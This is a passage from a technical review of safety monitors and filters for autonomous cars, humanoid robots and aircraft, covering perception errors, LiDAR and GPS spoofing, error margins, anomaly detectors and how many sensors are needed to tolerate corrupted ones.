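*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal collisions of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier ahead. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after changing its classification of the object. The paper does not claim that these errors caused the crashes, but a monitor using the same perception would have missed the same obstacles.

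Their design gives the monitor a LiDAR detector of its own, a geometric algorithm with no learned parts. Under stated conditions it finds every obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. An obstacle of known height is therefore certain to appear in the monitor's data at a known distance. From that distance and the strength of the brakes, an engineer can calculate the highest speed at which the guarantee holds. The drawback is needless braking, because the monitor treats an obstacle in the next lane like one straight ahead.

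A learned lane detector could prevent much of this braking, but safety standards prohibit the monitor from using such outputs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) traced how faults spread through the software to determine when an exception to this rule is harmless. Suppose one early processing stage supplies both the learned obstacle detector and the monitor. If the stage and the detector are both faulty, the car acts on the error with probability f₁f₃, where f₁ is the chance that the detector's fault passes to the planner and f₃ is the chance that the stage's fault passes to the monitor. With a fully separate monitor this probability is zero, so sharing the stage voids the guarantee.

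They do allow the monitor to use the lane detector, because neither that detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. In their simulation, however, a single network produces both outputs. Their definition of independence rules out a path from one output to the other, but not a common cause, such as sun glare, that corrupts both. They also assume that the sensors never fail.

### Car safety controllers given false objects

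*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measures what two common safety controllers do when the detector is wrong. Automatic emergency braking divides the estimated distance to the obstacle ahead by the closing speed, and brakes hard when this time to collision falls below 1.2 s. Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap of at least 1.8 s to the vehicle ahead. Both controllers received only a list of detected objects and the car's own motion, without the raw LiDAR data or the objects' true positions.

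Earlier research had shown that physical objects near a road can make LiDAR detectors miss, invent or misplace obstacles. Ganiuly and colleagues altered the detector's output directly in simulation, without reproducing a physical attack. They simulated highway following, stop-and-go traffic, sudden cut-ins, parked vehicles, curves and multi-vehicle traffic, and first ran each situation 120 times with correct perception. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of these 720 runs, always for a real hazard, and they report no collisions. They then repeated the situations with perception errors.

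| Error in the detector's output | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead vanishes for more than 0.4 s (highway) | Collision in 27.3% of runs; braking 0.6 s late on average |
| Phantom obstacle appears (highway) | Needless emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance reads 20% too long (highway) | Braking 0.5 s late on average; time to collision under 1.0 s in 18.7% of runs |
| Obstacle flickers from frame to frame (several situations) | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

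The collisions happened after the missing vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard assessment when the vehicle was already too close. Calculating a time to collision requires a closing speed, which the tracking software computes from successive positions, so a correct distance in the latest frame is not enough. The safety logic therefore depended on objects being tracked continuously, but nobody had written that assumption into its specification.

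Braking for phantom objects put the vehicle at risk of being hit from behind. In 38.7% of the runs with false braking, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 s immediately afterwards. Most of these phantoms had lasted less than 0.3 s.

Ganiuly and colleagues chose the size and duration of the errors, so their percentages do not show how often such failures would happen on real roads. They do not name the simulator, and some of their figures are hard to reconcile. Emergency braking begins only when the time to collision falls below 1.2 s, and it occurred in the normal runs, yet the shortest time to collision they report for those runs is 1.6 s. They also report a peak deceleration of at most 6.0 m/s² in normal emergency braking, but elsewhere state that it exceeds 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases. The direction of the effects is more credible than their size because it follows from the controllers'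 rules.

Neither controller had a safety proof, and the braking rule could not be proven safe at every speed. A car that closes on an obstacle at speed v and brakes at b needs a warning of at least v/(2b) seconds. With braking of 6 m/s², 1.2 s is enough only up to a closing speed of 14.4 m/s (52 km/h). The experiment is therefore evidence about ordinary driver-assistance logic, which has the same kind of trigger and fallback as runtime assurance but a weaker trigger condition.

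Ganiuly and colleagues also tried safeguards that left the perception software unchanged. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. Slowing down whenever perception became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened journeys by 6.8%. With all safeguards active, collisions across all situations fell by 68.9%. Like the A330's two-second rule near the ground, the three-frame rule delays the response to a real danger. At ten frames a second the delay is 0.2 s, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m in that time. A false obstacle that appears in three consecutive frames still triggers the brakes.

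### Humanoid safety filters under noise and delay

A humanoid robot has to track the distance from each limb to each obstacle, so its safety filter uses many estimates at once. *SPARK* (2025) presents a software kit with several such filters. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) ran these filters on a simulated Unitree G1 robot reaching for goals among stationary obstacles.

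The filters differ in how they correct a command:

- The potential field method (PFM) adds a push away from nearby obstacles.
- The sliding mode algorithm (SMA) pushes back along the steepest direction of a safety function when the robot approaches the boundary.
- The safe set algorithm (SSA) calculates an index of danger and, when the index is too high, requires it to fall at a minimum rate.
- The control barrier function (CBF) limits the rate of approach at all times, as in the car example.
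- The sublevel safe set algorithm (SSS) combines features of SSA and CBF.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran variants of SSA and SSS in their baseline test. SMA had the fewest collision steps, which are time steps in which some part of the robot overlaps an obstacle. PFM had the most collision steps but came closest to the goal. Because the measure reflects duration, one long contact can count as much as many brief ones.

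Two stress tests left the simulated world unchanged and corrupted only the distances that reached the filter. One added random noise with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.10 to each distance, and the other supplied distances up to ten simulation steps old. A third test varied the number of obstacles without corrupting anything. The table gives exact collision steps only for the third test, because the paper reports the other two as graphs and rankings.

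| Filter | Collision steps with 5, 15 and 30 obstacles | With noisy distances | With the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFM | 0, 258, 646 | Sharply worse at low and medium noise | Fewest collisions |
| SMA | 0, 168, 96 | Moderately worse | In between |
| SSS | 0, 164, 136 | Fairly stable | In between |
| CBF | 0, 35, 106 | Fairly stable | In between |
| SSA | 166, 314, 294 | Comparatively safe | Most collisions |

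The ranking of PFM and SSA thus reversed between noise and delay. Ghosh and colleagues give no cause, but the way the filters work suggests one. PFM turns each distance directly into a push, so noise that changes at every step makes the robot's movements jittery. SSA responds when any distance appears dangerous, and among many noisy distances some will be too short. If a hundred distances are about equal and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the smallest reading is on average about 0.12 too low. Such noise would make SSA intervene early, adding an unintended safety margin.

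Because the obstacles did not move, a delayed distance reading was wrong only by how far the robot had travelled since the measurement. The reading was usually too long while the robot approached an obstacle. A push that changes gradually with distance would still be nearly right, but a filter that acts only at a boundary may act after the robot has crossed it.

The results could also be due to chance. SMA, SSS and SSA all had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which is odd unless the results depend heavily on the particular layout. Ghosh and colleagues call the noise and delay results preliminary and studied only one benchmark task. The experiment still shows that a ranking of filters obtained with perfect perception need not hold with imperfect perception, since SMA had a clean baseline but got worse with noise.

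### A margin for estimation error

The standard repair makes the monitor act early enough to allow for the largest possible error. Let x be the true state and x̂ the estimate, and suppose they differ by at most e. Let h be the safety margin, which is zero or more inside the recoverable set. If h changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, then

|h(x) − h(x̂)| ≤ L |x − x̂| ≤ Le.

The true margin h(x) is therefore at least h(x̂) − Le. If the monitor demands

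h(x̂) ≥ Le,

the true margin cannot be negative. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.

For the car approaching the wall, h is the distance left after braking, d − v²/(2b). One metre of error in the distance changes h by one metre, so L = 1. An error of up to 3 m therefore requires a margin of 3 m, which gives the 30 m trigger found earlier.

An error in speed is harder to handle because its effect on h depends on the speed. If the speedometer may read 1 m/s too low, the car needs 2.6 m of extra margin at 20 m/s but only 0.7 m at 5 m/s. A single L has to cover the worst case over the whole range, so a car that can reach 40 m/s needs 5 m of margin at every speed. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, criticise Lipschitz margins for this reason, since they can be so large that the filter finds no acceptable command even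 when one exists.

A safety filter also has to ensure that each command is safe for the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the barrier condition to do this. Write the rate of change of h as A(x) + B(x)u, where u is the command. With the linear barrier condition used earlier, their requirement becomes

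A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − e(L_A + γL + L_B|u|) ≥ −γh(x̂).

L_A and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of A and B. The subtracted term is the maximum amount by which estimation error could overstate the command's safety. It grows with the size of the command because uncertainty about the state makes the effect of a strong command harder to predict. If only the car's distance is uncertain, L_A and L_B are zero and the term reduces to γe. At a reading of 50 m and 20 m/s, a 3 m error bound lowers the permitted acceleration from 2 to 0.8 m/s².

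Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. When they offset its measured tilt by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier filter let the robot leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. They then replaced the sensor with a model that estimated position and tilt from camera images, trained on 800 labelled images, and again assumed a maximum error of 0.2. The robust filter kept the robot safe, but the largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed maximum, so the guarantee did not strictly apply.

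### When no command suits every possible state

For the car, braking is the right response whether the wall is 24 m or 30 m away. In other systems, no single response is right for every possible position. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a system that must stay between −1 and 1 and drifts outwards, faster the further it is from the centre. If the estimate is 0 but the true position may be well to either side, the push needed could be to the left or the right. With their barrier function, no command is acceptable when the estimate is 0 and the possible error exceeds about 0.58.

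Calculating the margin better does not solve this. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) enforces the barrier condition over the whole set of possible states, which avoids the overly large margins of Lipschitz methods. But when Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a duality-based filter on a second system, it steered several trajectories into a region where no safe command remained. They propose additional barriers that confine the system to states where the same direction of command helps in every possible case. This excludes part of the safe set, and their analysis assumes commands of unlimited strength, which real motors and brakes cannot deliver.

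The stress test of the humanoid filters also produced repeated "No Solution" messages. Ghosh and colleagues did not count them, so it is unclear how many collisions the messages account for.

### GUARDIAN: filtering against every possible state

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) addresses perception errors that an attacker may have chosen. Its filter protects a system whose state estimate comes from a neural network.

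1. Before deployment, a computer solves a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbances. The result is a value V for every state. States with V of zero or more form the recoverable set.
2. During operation an observation arrives, such as a camera image. The designer assumes that an attacker has changed each of its values by at most ε, so the true image lies within a known range around the received one.
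3. A neural network verifier calculates bounds on the estimates that the network could produce from any image in this range. This is a mathematical bound on all such images, not a sample of them.
4. The filter widens these bounds by the network's own maximum error on unaltered images. The resulting box of states contains the true state.
5. The filter takes the command that the controller has proposed and finds the worst V that could follow from any state in the box under any permitted disturbance. If this is zero or more, the command passes.
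6. Otherwise the filter substitutes the command whose worst outcome is best.

With the car's 3 m distance error, this gives the same margin as before, because the nearest possible wall is always the worst case. It helps when the error varies from place to place. The verifier recalculates the box for each observation, so the filter can restrict the car more where perception is fragile and less elsewhere.

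The proof needs two more assumptions. Near the boundary of the recoverable set, one command direction must be safe for all relevant states, which rules out the dilemma of the system drifting from the centre. The box must also be small enough to fit within the region where this holds, which Rober and colleagues note must be checked during operation. If both assumptions hold, the true state remains recoverable even when part of the box lies outside the recoverable set, because the command pushes every doubtful state in a safe direction.

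The GUARDIAN filter was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. The aircraft estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels and had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. An attack with ε = 0.021 drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the observations. The calculation took about 0.03 s per step, within the 0.1 s between commands.

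In a second test, a vehicle located itself by its distances from four landmarks. Under attack, an ordinary filter based on the same kind of value function let some trajectories leave the safe area, while GUARDIAN kept them all inside. When the landmarks were badly placed, GUARDIAN kept the vehicle farther from the boundary in the areas where the attack was most effective.

Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with measurement-robust barrier functions and two later variants on a system with one state variable. GUARDIAN was less conservative than two of these methods and safer than the third, and all three failed in some way when the measurement error was doubled. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, since Rober and colleagues chose the example and the other methods were not designed for attacks. GUARDIAN is also limited by step 1, where the computation grows exponentially with the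 number of state variables. A humanoid robot has dozens of these, compared with three for the taxiing aircraft.

### Where the error bound comes from

Every version of the repair needs a number for the largest error, and the proofs do not supply it. Dean and colleagues derive one from the density of training data. In their model the error at a state is at most

Kr + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance r of that state, and K and σ describe the learning method and the noise. Quadrupling the nearby examples halves the second term. They call this a simplified model, and note that machine learning research usually analyses average errors, whereas a safety proof requires a bound at every point.

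More often, engineers measure errors on validation data that they held back from training. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a statistical bound. With 999 measured errors, engineers set e to the 990th smallest, and the next error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding e. The method works without knowledge of the network's internals, but the new case must come from the same conditions as the old ones. A 1% rate is also high for a detector that runs ten times a second, since it allows 360 errors larger than e every hour. These would probably come in clusters, because whatever causes a large error in one frame is usually still present in the next.

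Even this assurance does not hold under new conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) states that calibration data from training conditions cannot simply be reused after a shift. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of assurance by the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If fog makes this value 0.2, a 99% assurance can fall to 79%, but an engineer cannot know the value without data from the fog. The same paper describes a running statistic that grows when new data stop resembling the old. Applying it to errors in a car's distance estimates would require the true distances, which the car does not know on the road.

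*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) warns that its conformal guarantees may fail when a robot's interactions with others shift the distribution of what it encounters. For example, a car that brakes earlier because of a new margin will meet drivers who react differently from those in the validation data.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) constructs a filter that doesn't require a known error bound. The system stays in the original safe set if the errors are small, but only in an inflated version of that set if they are larger. For the car, an inflation of 2 m could mean stopping 2 m beyond the front of the wall. The designer still needs the error bound to know which guarantee applies.

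Some perception failures have no useful bound. When a detector misses a truck, it either reports the distance to whatever lies behind the truck or gives no estimate, so adding a margin of 3 m or even 10 m doesn't help. A margin suits the 20% distance bias in the LiDAR experiment much better than the vanishing vehicle, although the vanishing vehicle caused the collisions and resembles the fatal crashes described in Perception Simplex. GUARDIAN has a similar gap because its bound, ε, covers small changes to every pixel but not a new object in the scene. If an attack exceeds ε, the filter still calculates a box, but the box may not contain the true state, and nothing signals the error.

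### What larger margins cost

A designer who is unsure of e can choose a larger value, but the car will then stop unnecessarily more often. With a bound of 10 m, the monitor intervenes at a reading of 37 m, when the wall may be 47 m away. In that case, the monitor would override a controller that planned to brake gently from 40 m before it had started braking.

The margin also remains at low speed. When the car is almost stationary, its braking distance is close to zero, but the monitor still requires a reading of at least e. If e is 3 m, the car has to stop at a reading of 3 m, when the true distance may be as much as 6 m. Even if the reading is exact, the car stops 3 m short of every obstacle, so it can't park in an ordinary space or pull up close behind other cars in a queue. Designers can use a smaller bound at short range if the sensor is more accurate there, but then they have to justify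 several bounds instead of one.

The LiDAR experiment gives a rough idea of how an added margin would affect driving, because underestimating distances has much the same effect on the controller. When the detector underestimated distances, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent and average speed in stop-and-go traffic fell by 8.1%. Each needless stop also risks a rear-end collision, which the formula h(x̂) ≥ Le does not take into account.

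Varying the margin with the quality of perception would reduce these drawbacks. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* suggests falling back to a more conservative filter whenever the robot's inferences appear unreliable. This reserves the large margin for when it is needed, provided that the system recognises those occasions, but the small margin would stay in place if a detector were wrong with high confidence.

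## Satellite navigation spoofing and aircraft terrain warnings

Spoofing is the broadcast of counterfeit satellite signals, from which a navigation receiver calculates a false position, altitude or time and reports it as valid. Jamming only drowns out the real signals, so the receiver has no position to report. On an airliner, spoofed values can reach both the navigation system and the terrain warning system. The aircraft may then drift off course while the system that should warn the crew relies on the same false data.

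The monitor here, the ground proximity warning system, sounds "Pull up!" and the pilots have to climb, so the pilots are the fallback. An alarm alone is not runtime assurance in the strict sense, but this one's trigger condition can fail in the same way.

### How the terrain warning depends on satellite data

The basic part of the terrain warning system uses radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground directly below. This part is unaffected by spoofing but gives little notice of a steep slope ahead. The enhanced part looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. According to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the enhanced part can take its horizontal position from inertial sensors if GPS fails, but it relies on GPS for altitude.

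In simplified form, the system warns when

estimated altitude − height of the terrain ahead < required clearance.

If the GPS altitude is far too low, the system warns of terrain when there is none nearby. A GPS altitude that is too high would be more dangerous. For example, if an aircraft at 8,500 feet is heading for a 9,000-foot ridge and its GPS altitude is 3,000 feet too high, the system calculates a clearance of 2,500 feet and may not give a warning. The crew reports collected by OPSGROUP are mainly about false warnings. Crews notice these, but they have nothing to report when a warning is missing unless the aircraft comes close to the ground.

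### How often spoofing happens

CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, dates the marked rise in interference to August 2023. According to the guide, civil flights are affected mainly because their routes pass over or near conflict zones, where militaries use false signals against drones and missiles. OPSGROUP, a network of people in international flight operations, found no case of anyone deliberately targeting an airliner.

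OPSGROUP's report, to which 950 people from across the industry contributed, estimates that spoofing affected 300 flights a day in the first half of 2024 and 1,500 a day by that summer, though its total of 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August averages about 1,300 a day. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of about 900 flights a day, but that figure comes from a different count and covers GPS interference in general, so it does not show that spoofing has declined. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's July 2026 bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, gives no daily total but concludes that the interference has become more intense and sophisticated and its effects more severe.

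Only some of these flights get a false terrain warning. One air traffic control centre received 2,021 reports of jamming and spoofing in the first seven months of 2024 and classified 595 as spoofing. It recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers. These figures probably understate the problem, because controllers do not report every event and many false warnings come hours after the spoofing, in another centre's airspace.

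### What crews saw and whether the system recovered

In March 2024, the captain of a Boeing 777 heard a "pull up!" warning at 32,000 feet over Pakistan, far above any terrain (Tong and Churchill, 2024, *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*). Other crews told OPSGROUP that they could not silence warnings that continued from cruise to landing. Some saw their position shift on the map or the aircraft's clock jump to another date, and several almost landed on the wrong parallel runway.

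Obeying a false warning is also risky. At cruising altitude an aircraft has little spare thrust, so it quickly loses speed in a steep climb, and some crews reported speeds falling into the red band on the display. EASA says that some false warnings led to rapid climbs without clearance, and that terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts. A crew responding to a false terrain warning may therefore get less help avoiding other aircraft.

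Most aircraft recover fully in flight after spoofing ends, according to OPSGROUP, but a growing number do not recover before landing. The terrain system can keep the false position or altitude in memory after the GPS receiver has returned to normal, which is why some false warnings surprise crews at the destination. The receiver may also appear normal while it still holds false data about the satellites' orbits. OPSGROUP suspects that this happened on a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024, whose tracking data remained disturbed for the rest of the flight after early exposure to spoofing.

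Switching the terrain computer off and on at its circuit breaker may clear the stored values. Operators that do this have seen no further false warnings, but OPSGROUP calls the evidence anecdotal. Many crews have no approved procedure for this reset, and on some aircraft, such as the A330, the breakers are outside the cockpit.

### What the guidance tells crews to do

Pilots get no specific cockpit alert for spoofing. EASA advises them to check their position against ground-based navigation aids and the satellite time against another clock, report irregularities and follow the manufacturer's instructions. Its bulletin also sets out radio phrases for a pilot who climbs because of a terrain alert, so that controllers can warn nearby traffic. None of this is mandatory, because EASA does not currently regard the problem as an unsafe condition that would justify a binding directive.

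OPSGROUP advises crews to inhibit the look-ahead function at cruising altitude before they enter a spoofing area, if the airline's procedures allow it. It also advises them to base their reminder to restore the function on a place along the route, not a time, because the aircraft's clock may be wrong. Under the guidance, crews should still immediately obey every warning from the basic system.

Deselecting GPS in the flight management computer only stops that computer from using the false position. The receiver still sends the false position to the terrain system, although many pilots believe that deselecting GPS protects that system. Pilots have no switch that isolates the receiver from everything else.

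Inhibiting the terrain warning function makes sense at 35,000 feet because no mountain is that high, so any warning there is false. The danger comes during the descent, if the crew forgets to restore the function or restores it while it is still using a false altitude.

### How false alarms disable a working monitor

A warning protects an aircraft only if the pilots act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that terrain threatens one flight in 100,000 and the system always detects it. If false warnings occur on one flight in 10,000, about one warning in eleven is genuine. If spoofing raises the rate of false warnings to one flight in 100, only about one in a thousand is genuine. The system still detects every real threat, but pilots have much less reason to believe its warnings.

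OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024), a notice from July of that year, described crews as getting used to ignoring warnings they had once always followed. The later report describes slower reactions and a loss of trust, and warns that crews may take genuine alerts from the basic system less seriously, even though spoofing cannot corrupt them. In Hunt's article, the president of the international pilots' federation says the false warnings are becoming normalized and fears that pilots will lose trust in critical safety systems.

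This evidence is limited to crew reports and a survey with almost 2,000 responses, in which 69% of crew members rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme. Pilots who had experienced spoofing were probably more likely to respond, and nobody measured their reaction times. The mechanism is still plausible, and the designers of Auto GCAS took the same risk seriously.

OPSGROUP proposes that pilots take a few seconds, perhaps five, to judge a warning before they respond. This would prevent some dangerous climbs at high altitude, but it also adds that time to what runtime assurance calls the switching delay. In five seconds at 250 knots, an aircraft covers about 640 metres, so if the warning is genuine, the crew starts to climb that much closer to the terrain.

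A crew that ignores the warning delays its response indefinitely, and one that inhibits the look-ahead function removes the monitor altogether. Either can happen without a component failing, so a maintenance test could find the terrain computer, its map and the loudspeaker working correctly even though the aircraft had flown its approach with no effective look-ahead protection.

OPSGROUP proposes longer-term measures to stop the false data at the source. Directional antennas, estimated at $10,000 to $100,000 each, can reject signals from the wrong part of the sky. Signal authentication would let a receiver recognise counterfeits. Adding a second satellite system gives little lasting protection, because a spoofer can imitate any open signal.

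### Anomaly detectors and their blind spot

At 32,000 feet, pilots know from their altitude that a terrain warning must be false. An automatic safety filter has no such general knowledge, so engineers often add an anomaly detector, a type of assumption monitor. From the last state estimate and the plant model, the system predicts the next measurement ŷ. When the actual measurement y arrives, the detector raises an alarm if

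|y − ŷ| > δ,

where δ is a threshold that the designer chooses. If there is no alarm, the system moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the measurement. A low threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms from ordinary noise.

Such a test should easily catch crude spoofing. OPSGROUP notes that the false position is typically 60 to 200 or more nautical miles from the true one. Receivers accept it because jamming often comes first, leaving them with no recent position for comparison. OPSGROUP therefore recommends that receivers compare any new signal with the time and orbital data already in memory, and reject it if the difference is too large.

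A slow drift is much harder to catch. Suppose the car approaching the wall measures its distance ten times a second, corrects its estimate by a tenth of each mismatch, and raises an alarm if the mismatch exceeds 0.5 m. A fault then makes the sensor over-read by a further 4 cm at every measurement. The estimate follows the sensor, so the next prediction is also too long. The mismatch levels off at 0.4 m, which is too small to raise the alarm. After ten seconds the sensor over-reads by 4 m and the estimate is about 3.6 m too long. If the monitor triggers at that moment and has no margin for sensor error, the car hits the wall at 7.6 m/s.

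The detector judges each mismatch only by its size. Ordinary noise varies in sign, so its effects largely cancel, but here every mismatch has the same sign and the corrections add up. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) showed that a persistent bias too small to trigger such a detector can make a safety filter accept unsafe commands.

### Testing the direction of the mismatch

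Arnström and Teixeira also propose a detector for this kind of bias. For each measurement, it calculates a score ρ, which is the rise in the estimated safety margin that the measurement causes, divided by the largest rise any measurement could cause without exceeding δ. A score of 1 means the measurement raises the estimated margin as much as the size test permits, and a negative score means it lowers the estimated margin. The detector averages ρ over a short period and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a second threshold.

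The detector was tested in simulation on an object described by its position and velocity. The object must not cross a line, but its controller constantly pushes it towards that line. The averaging period was 0.25 s and the example threshold was 0.9. When the false data was persistently biased towards safety, ρ stayed at 1 and the average crossed the threshold after about 0.2 s. False data of the same size but in random directions raised no alarm, which was right for this detector because the safety filter still worked under the random errors.

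In the car example, ρ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch the drift but 0.9 would miss it. Averaging over a longer period makes a lower threshold practical, because random noise cancels more completely, but it also delays the alarm. Arnström and Teixeira give no false alarm rate under ordinary noise, and one simple simulation cannot show how well the detector would work on a real vehicle.

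An error in the plant model can also look like a biased sensor. If a strong headwind slows the car more than the model predicts, the true distance to the wall is repeatedly longer than predicted, and the detector may raise an alarm about a sensor that is working correctly. The alarm shows that measurements and predictions disagree suspiciously, but an engineer still has to find out which is wrong.

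### Limits on the worst hidden error

Even with a good detector, some error can remain hidden. If engineers know how large it can become, they can build a margin for it into the safety filter. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculate such a limit for linear systems, even if every sensor is false. As long as the ordinary size test raises no alarm, and once the effects of the starting state have faded, the estimation error is at most

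G₁w + G₂δ.

Here w is the disturbance bound and δ is the detector's threshold. G₁ measures how far disturbances can push the true state away from the estimate when no authentic measurement corrects the estimate. G₂ measures how far mismatches below the threshold can push the estimate away from the true state. The limit does not depend on the pattern of the false data, so a designer can calculate it before deployment.

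In their example, a simulated system with two state variables, w is 0.5 and δ is 1.72, the level at which ordinary disturbances never cause an alarm. The limit is

9.97 × 0.5 + 8.36 × 1.72 ≈ 19.4,

whereas the error with honest sensors is at most 1.22. A safety filter with a margin for the smaller figure kept the system safe under ordinary disturbances but failed when the sensor data were false. With a margin for the larger figure, it kept the system safe in both simulations. The price is a margin for an error sixteen times as large.

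The limit exists only if the plant is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades without further correction. An error in the car's estimated distance does not fade, so it can keep growing for as long as a hidden drift continues. Stafström and colleagues suggest adding a local controller to stabilise an unstable plant, but that controller would need trustworthy measurements of its own.

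Lowering the detector's threshold reduces the hidden error but causes false alarms. Stafström and colleagues prove that if the threshold is high enough to rule out false alarms, their error limit for falsified sensors is never below the limit for genuine ones, and in practice it is almost always higher. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, each lasting 100 s, they could often lower the threshold by a quarter without many more false alarms. In the two-variable example, this would reduce the limit for falsified sensors from 19.4 to 15.8. Even a threshold of zero would leave it at 5.0, because disturbances would still move the true state and no genuine measurement would reveal the change.

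The designer can also reduce the influence of false measurements by making the estimator give less weight to all measurements. Giving them no weight would remove that influence entirely, but the estimator would then gain no information from genuine measurements either. Stafström and colleagues developed a method for choosing a compromise and tested it on 100 random systems. Compared with a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, their method brought the limits for false and genuine measurements closer together, but it usually increased the errors when the measurements were genuine.

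Across another 1,000 random systems with the new estimator, the calculated limit was never more than 1.44 times the true worst case and was within 7% of it for 90% of the systems, so the limits were not overly cautious. All these systems were linear simulations with a known disturbance bound, so the figures do not carry over directly to an aircraft or a car.

Safety filters can use smaller margins if some sensors are certain to remain uncompromised. Stafström and colleagues cite a 2024 design by Tan and co-authors that modifies the control barrier function on this assumption. On an airliner, two GPS receivers would not satisfy it, since both pick up the same false signals. Inertial sensors could provide the independent measurement, but many newer units use GPS to correct their drift, so their combined position can also be false. The filter would therefore have to use the purely inertial position,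 which spoofing does not affect but which becomes less accurate during the flight.

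## Corrupted measurements in a mobile network: when no monitor can tell safe from unsafe

A safety filter can use a smaller margin if its designer knows which sensors an attacker cannot reach. Often the designer knows only that some sensors may give false readings, not which ones. Whether a monitor can still protect the system then depends on how many sensors there are and what each measures. In some systems no monitor can, because a safe state and an unsafe one produce the same readings.

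### How many sensors it takes to outvote an attacker

Suppose the car approaching the wall has several distance sensors, all exact unless corrupted by an attacker, who controls at most one. At 20 m/s the monitor has to intervene at 27 m. If the car has two sensors and they read 27 m and 33 m, one must be false, but the monitor cannot tell which. The car has to brake now if the wall is at 27 m, but can safely continue if it is at 33 m. Better software would not help, because its input would be the same in both cases. With a third sensor, the monitor can use the distance that at least two sensors report, since at most one is false.

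The same reasoning works for any number of corrupted sensors. Let q be the largest number the attacker may control. A distance is consistent with the readings if at most q sensors contradict it, because the attacker could have corrupted exactly those. The true distance is always consistent. With 2q + 1 sensors, at least q + 1 are correct and contradict any other distance, so only the true distance is consistent. With 2q sensors, the attacker can make q of them agree on a false distance, which is also consistent because only the other q contradict it.

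Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting for it. If at most q sensors are corrupted, then among q + 1 sensors at least one is correct, and it will disagree with the false ones. Detection is enough for the redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS when its two sensors disagree. But if a car's monitor stopped acting whenever its sensors disagreed, an attacker could turn it off by making them disagree.

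### Sensors that measure different things

Most systems have several quantities to track, and no single sensor measures them all. Engineers call a system observable if they can calculate its whole state from a series of measurements and the plant model. The car is observable from distance readings alone, because successive distances also give its speed. A speedometer alone isn't enough, because the same speed readings are possible at any distance from the wall.

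A system is 2q-sparse observable if it remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), Shoukry and Tabuada proved that a computer can recover the state of a linear system despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the system has this property. If every sensor directly measures the same single quantity, at least one sensor must remain after 2q are removed, so the system again needs at least 2q + 1 sensors. Recovery is therefore impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) states the condition in terms of error correction, which lets a receiver repair a garbled message. A code can repair any q errors only if every two valid messages differ in more than 2q places.

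Having many sensors is not enough. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle on a plane with eight sensors, two for each position coordinate and two for each velocity component. One corrupted sensor is enough to make the vehicle's position uncertain. If both sensors for one coordinate are removed, only velocity readings remain in that direction, and they do not reveal position. Velocity stays observable after any two sensors are removed, because it can also be computed from position readings. A controller can therefore guarantee a speed limit despite any one corrupted sensor, but the same argument does not guarantee that the vehicle stays inside a fence.

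### A load controller that depends on handsets

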